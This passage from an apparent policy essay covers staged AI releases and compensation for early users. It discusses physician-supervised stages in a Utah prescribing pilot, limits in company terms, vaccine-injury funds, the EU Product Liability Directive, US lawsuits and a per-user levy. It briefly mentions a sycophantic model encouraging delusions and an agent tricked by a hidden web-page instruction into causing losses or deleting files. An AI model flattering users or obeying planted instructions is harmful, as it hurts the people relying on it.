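3. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, the state can learn about the AI's mistakes while the physician stops most of them from reaching patients. In the second stage, patients bear more risk, but the physician still looks at every decision, so someone should notice a far larger share of the visible mistakes than if the company waited for complaints.

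If the AI chooses the wrong treatment for one patient in 100, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63% among the first 100 patients and over 99% among the first 500. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chances are only about 10% and 39%. Finding no mistakes among all 500 would rule out error rates above about 0.6% at 95% confidence. The stages are therefore large enough to reveal common mistakes, and the short list of treatments limits the damage from rare ones.

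The physician can check whether a prescription looks right but may never hear about a bad reaction a patient has at home two weeks later. The supervision also loosens based on the number of patients treated. A stronger design would require a satisfactory error rate as well before each step, so that a bad result among the first 100 would automatically delay the second stage.

No physician could approve every reply from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But the method would suit an AI agent that makes a smaller number of important decisions, such as paying invoices or deleting files. A person could approve the first 100 payments, review the next 400 within a day, and then check a sample of the rest.

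### How the rules compare

| Rules | Size of first stage | Consent | Stopping | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research rules, where they apply | Part of the plan under review | Usually required | Review board can withdraw approval | To participants |
| EU real-world tests | Developer proposes, authority approves | Required, except in some police tests | Fix, suspend or end after a serious incident | To participants and the authority |
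| EU sandboxes | Part of the agreed plan | Depends on the plan | Authority can suspend or end the test | Exit report, public only if both sides agree |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | No limit | Not required | Commission can restrict or recall a model | Serious incidents to the AI Office |
| California and New York | No limit | Not required | No rule for ending a release | Public safety plans, incidents to the state |
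| US interventions of June 2026 | Government approved OpenAI's customers | Not required | By order, without a published threshold | Few reasons made public |
| September accord | No limit announced | None announced | None announced | Outside auditors |
| Utah pilot | 100 patients, then 500 | Separate from the staging | No error threshold reported | Stages announced publicly |

The rules are strictest where the law already requires permission. Nolla Health could not let software prescribe medicine without Utah's agreement, so the state could set conditions. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot needs no licence to launch it in the United States or Europe, even if many people will ask it for medical advice. To limit the first stage of such a release, a government would have to require a permit or find other leverage.

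The June directive shows that export controls can provide that leverage, but they are poorly suited to the purpose. They are designed to control where technology goes, and they give the government no obvious way to require consent, follow-up or help for injured users. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted more control over Europe's own AI. An American order can cut off access to a model for users outside the United States, who have no vote on how the government uses that power.

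## Who pays when an early user is harmed?

Few of the rules on AI releases provide money for someone who has already been hurt. Early users sometimes receive something, but usually for taking part or finding a fault. Members of Project Glasswing shared up to $100 million in usage credits, while most early users get only access, which they may have to pay for. Security researchers can earn bounties, such as the $25,000 OpenAI offered in 2025 for a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of a set of dangerous biology and chemistry questions. Compensation for an injury depends instead on what happened to the person, and an injured user normally has to sue to get it.

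An ordinary user whose bad experience reveals a fault has no right to a reward either. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company use feedback "without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic's and Google's terms contain similar clauses.

### What users agree to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer their consumer products "as is" and limit what they will pay if something goes wrong. The table compares OpenAI's terms, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's US terms (2026).

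| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the company will pay | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Who must cover the company's losses from their use | Businesses | All users | Businesses |
| Stated exceptions to the limit | Whatever the law requires | Whatever the law requires | The same, plus gross negligence and wilful misconduct |

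A tester of Claude for Chrome who paid $200 a month could therefore recover at most $1,200 under these terms, even if a hidden instruction on a web page caused a much larger loss. Anthropic's limit also applies to claims of negligence and strict liability (liability without fault), and to foreseeable damage. OpenAI also requires most disputes to go to private arbitration, one user at a time, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account.

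Previews come with even less protection. For anything offered on an "alpha, preview, early access, or beta basis", OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude any promise to cover a customer's legal costs and all warranties, including any that a user's data will be secure. A version of OpenAI's business terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, disclaims all liability for beta services. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* let business customers use previews only for evaluation and testing, but Google exempts many models on its main platform for building agents.

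This makes commercial sense, since a company can't promise much about a product it is still testing. But it leaves people using the least tested products with the weakest contractual claims.

The liability limits apply only as far as the law allows. California law governs OpenAI's and Google's terms, and courts there generally refuse to enforce a clause that excuses fraud, wilful injury or gross negligence. The limits also don't bind bystanders, who never agreed to them. A bystander can sue for the whole loss, but first has to find out that a model was involved and whose it was.

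### What research participants are owed

In medical research, by contrast, the Declaration of Helsinki requires appropriate treatment and compensation for people harmed by taking part in a study. EU law on drug trials requires each member state to have a compensation system that suits the size of the risk, through insurance, a guarantee or an equivalent. Insurance matters because a small company may not survive a disaster. TeGenero, whose antibody injured six men in a London trial in 2006, was insolvent within months.

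The United States requires much less. Under the Common Rule, if a study involves more than minimal risk, researchers must tell participants whether any compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but they don't have to provide either. The rule does forbid consent forms that make participants waive their legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. Anthropic's consumer terms, which limit liability for negligence to a few months' fees, would be hard to reconcile with that ban.

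### Compensation for vaccine injuries

Vaccines offer a closer model for products that reach millions of people. In the 1980s, lawsuits were driving American manufacturers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation programme, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person files a claim against the government and does not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or the manufacturer careless.

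Claimants do have to show that the vaccine caused the injury. An official table makes this easier by listing injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear. Intussusception, for instance, qualifies if it starts within 21 days of a rotavirus vaccination. The programme presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury unless the government proves another cause. For an unlisted injury, the claimant has to prove causation, which is much harder.

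In return, people give up some of their right to sue. They must go through the programme before suing a manufacturer, and they can't sue after accepting an award. An award includes at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, in addition to medical costs and lost earnings. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that even people who reject an award can't sue over the vaccine's design.

A table of this kind can't list an unknown harm, so the first people to suffer it face the harder test. The American programme partly remedies this. When officials add an injury to the table, people who suffered it up to eight years earlier have two years to file a claim. An AI fund would need the same feature, because otherwise early users would supply the evidence for the table and only later users would benefit.

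### The EU's new liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. The preamble in the law's final draft, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes clear that this covers AI systems that people use over the internet.

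Several of its rules favour early users:

- A free product counts if a company supplies it commercially, so a free preview would normally be covered.
- No contract can limit or exclude the liability, so a $100 cap has no effect on these claims.
- A list of warnings does not make a defective product safe.
- A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
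- A third party's contribution does not reduce what the company owes the victim. If an attacker tricks an AI agent into deleting someone's family photographs, the developer cannot deduct the attacker's share.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. That could matter a great deal to a user who has only their own chat history when the company has all the logs.

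The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. A phishing victim would therefore have no claim under the directive for stolen savings. Most of the women in Grok's pictures would also have no claim unless the experience had made them ill. A company such as Hugging Face would have none because the directive compensates only individuals. They would all have to rely on other laws.

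It is also uncertain how the directive applies to bad advice. According to the preamble, information, such as media files and e-books, is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is information, like a mistake in a book. The injured person could reply that the answer is the software's behaviour, which the directive covers. I don't expect a quick resolution.

Companies can probably avoid liability under the directive for harm done in tests before release, because it exempts a manufacturer that has neither put the product on the market nor put it into service in the EU. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should answer for such harm after recent incidents with AI agents. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more claims, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's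 centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over reviving such rules.

Each member state must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany followed in October, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

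### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the directive, a company is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. When this development-risk defence succeeds, the injured person bears the loss.

Interpreting the previous directive in 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company knew. OpenAI therefore could not have used the defence for the sycophantic GPT-4o by arguing that it had not tested for sycophancy, because Anthropic already had a test.

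A producer may also lose the defence if it knows that a risk exists, even if it cannot tell which cases will cause harm. In 2001 an English court held blood suppliers liable under the old rules to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood was infected, although no test could then identify which. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model sometimes encourages delusions could not escape liability by showing that it could not predict in which conversations this would happen. The defence would then cover only harms whose existence was undiscoverable, so it would not cover a known type of harm just because its frequency or severity was unknown.

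Rare harms are a difficult case. If finding a defect would have taken a trial with 300,000 users, the developer could argue that no practical test would have revealed it. The injured person could answer that scientists knew how to run a trial that large, but the company chose not to pay for one. The directive makes no express exception for tests that cost too much.

The defence is harder to use for a product that can be updated, because the directive treats the product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. What is known at any time during that period counts, as well as what was known at launch. The developer of a hosted chatbot therefore can't rely on what was known in January if it leaves a fault in place after researchers publish it in June. It also can't argue that the product was safe when first released if a later update, or the lack of a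 necessary one, made it unsafe.

If the chatbot injured someone in February, the developer could argue that the defect was undiscoverable at the time. The injured person could argue that the defence fails because the defect became discoverable while the developer still controlled the product. The wording can support either reading, and no court has yet heard a case under it. On the developer's reading, the earliest users get no compensation for the injuries that led to the defect's discovery.

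A developer that publishes a model's weights may face less liability, because it cannot update copies on other people's computers and can argue that its control ended at release. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer that keeps the ability to withdraw a model may therefore face more liability than one that gives it up.

Member states can limit or remove the defence. They may keep existing national rules that do so, or introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. To introduce a new rule, a state must notify the Commission and wait up to six months. Inside Privacy lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland has never had it and does not plan to introduce it. Reed Smith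 reports that Hungary restricts it for medicines and Germany for genetically engineered products. Two early users with the same injury from the same undiscoverable fault could therefore get different results in Helsinki and Berlin.

The usual argument for the defence is that liability cannot make a company prevent harm from a fault it could not have discovered, and may discourage useful products. This argument is weaker for a staged release, because even a developer that cannot discover a fault beforehand decides how many people to expose to it, how closely to watch them and how fast to react. If the developer has to pay for injuries from undiscoverable faults, it has a reason to keep the first group small. It can also spread the cost of an injury across all its customers, which the injured person cannot do.

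### The American lawsuits

American claims depend mostly on state law, and so far they have produced more allegations and settlements than rulings on who should pay.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger, and that its negligence contributed to their son's death. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms by using the service without a parent's permission and getting around its safeguards. It also cited the clause under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk. These are the two sides' claims, not a court's findings.

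The companion chatbot company Character.AI faced similar claims from families, including the mother of a Florida boy who killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The ruling meant only that the claims could succeed if the facts were proved. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and no court decided whether they were liable, so the settlement gives later families little to rely on.

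In one pending case about harm to a bystander, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech, but the widow argues that this does not protect it from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

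On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight separate suits with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents injured users and their families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

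The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state can prove that, it would weaken any claim that the harm was an unavoidable result of testing. But states usually sue for penalties and changes in a company's conduct, so a victory would not necessarily compensate the people or companies that the product harmed.

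Proving causation will be hard in many of the private cases. Suppose one person in 10,000 would suffer a certain kind of crisis without using a chatbot, and using one raises the rate to 1.9 in 10,000. The chatbot then causes nearly half of the crises among its users, but any one of those crises is still slightly more likely than not to have happened without it. A court that relied only on these statistics would reject every claim. Chat logs can help by showing what the model said to a particular person, though they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

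### Insurance and its exclusions

Strict liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it is worth little if the developer cannot pay. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, as it does for drivers. Insurers might also demand precautions, such as a smaller first stage or outside monitoring, before agreeing to cover a release.

Insurers have so far become less willing to cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for claims because insurers would not offer enough. If a government made insurance compulsory while insurers refused to sell it, it would in effect ban releases by any company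 not rich enough to insure itself.

Insurers' reluctance is understandable. They can cope with thousands of unrelated car accidents because the total changes little from year to year, but one faulty update can injure users everywhere in the same week.

### A levy on each user

A no-fault fund could pay injured people faster than the courts, and without a dispute over whether the product was defective. The Product Liability Directive expressly allows member states to set up such funds for victims who cannot get compensation from anyone else, preferably without using public money. A levy on each user would be the simplest way to pay for one.

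Suppose a developer plans a first stage of one million users, and the average serious injury costs $500,000 in treatment, lost earnings and other compensation. Before running costs, the levy per user needed to cover the expected injuries is $500,000 multiplied by the injury rate.

| Injury rate | Expected injuries | Levy per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $5 |
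| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $50 |

If the rate is known to be one in 100,000, random variation is a small problem. The chance of more than 15 injuries is only about 5%, so a levy of $7.50 would nearly always be enough. But the developer may not know before release which row applies. A fund that charges $5 when the true rate is one in 10,000 will collect $5 million and owe $50 million.

Faults that affect everyone at once are harder for the fund to cover. The rare faulty update described earlier would also injure an average of ten people a year among a million users, so the levy is again $5. But the fund would pay nothing in most years, then owe $500 million, or a hundred years of levies, in a year with 1,000 injuries.

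Experience would improve the estimate, but less than it might appear. If the first million users made no claims, the rule of three would put the claim rate below three in a million, and the fund could cut the levy to $1.50. But if only one injured person in ten knew they could claim, as many as 30 of those users might have been injured, and the fund would look healthy because most of them didn't know about it.

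If only early users paid the levy, they would fund their own compensation, while later users got a safer product without contributing. Spreading the first stage's expected $5 million over 100 million eventual users would cost each of them five cents. A flat levy on the whole industry would be easy to collect, but it would charge careful and careless developers the same. A levy that rose with a developer's record of injuries would work more like the taxes on harm in the economic models.

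American nuclear operators face a similar uncertainty, and they pay for part of the risk only after an accident. Each buys as much private insurance as the law requires, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to the rest. AI developers could do the same, and then nobody would have to guess the price of an unknown harm in advance. But they would have to stay solvent until payment was due, and a careful company might have to pay for harm caused by a reckless competitor.

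A developer running a small preview doesn't need to wait for any of this. It could promise to pay for treatment and lost earnings if the model seriously injures one of its first 1,000 users, and let an independent panel decide the claims. At an injury rate of one in 100,000, the expected cost is $5,000. At one in 333, the highest rate that a pilot of that size with no injuries couldn't rule out, it is about $1.5 million, which is still small for a company that gives its first partners $100 million in credits. The panel could hear bystanders' claims on the same terms.
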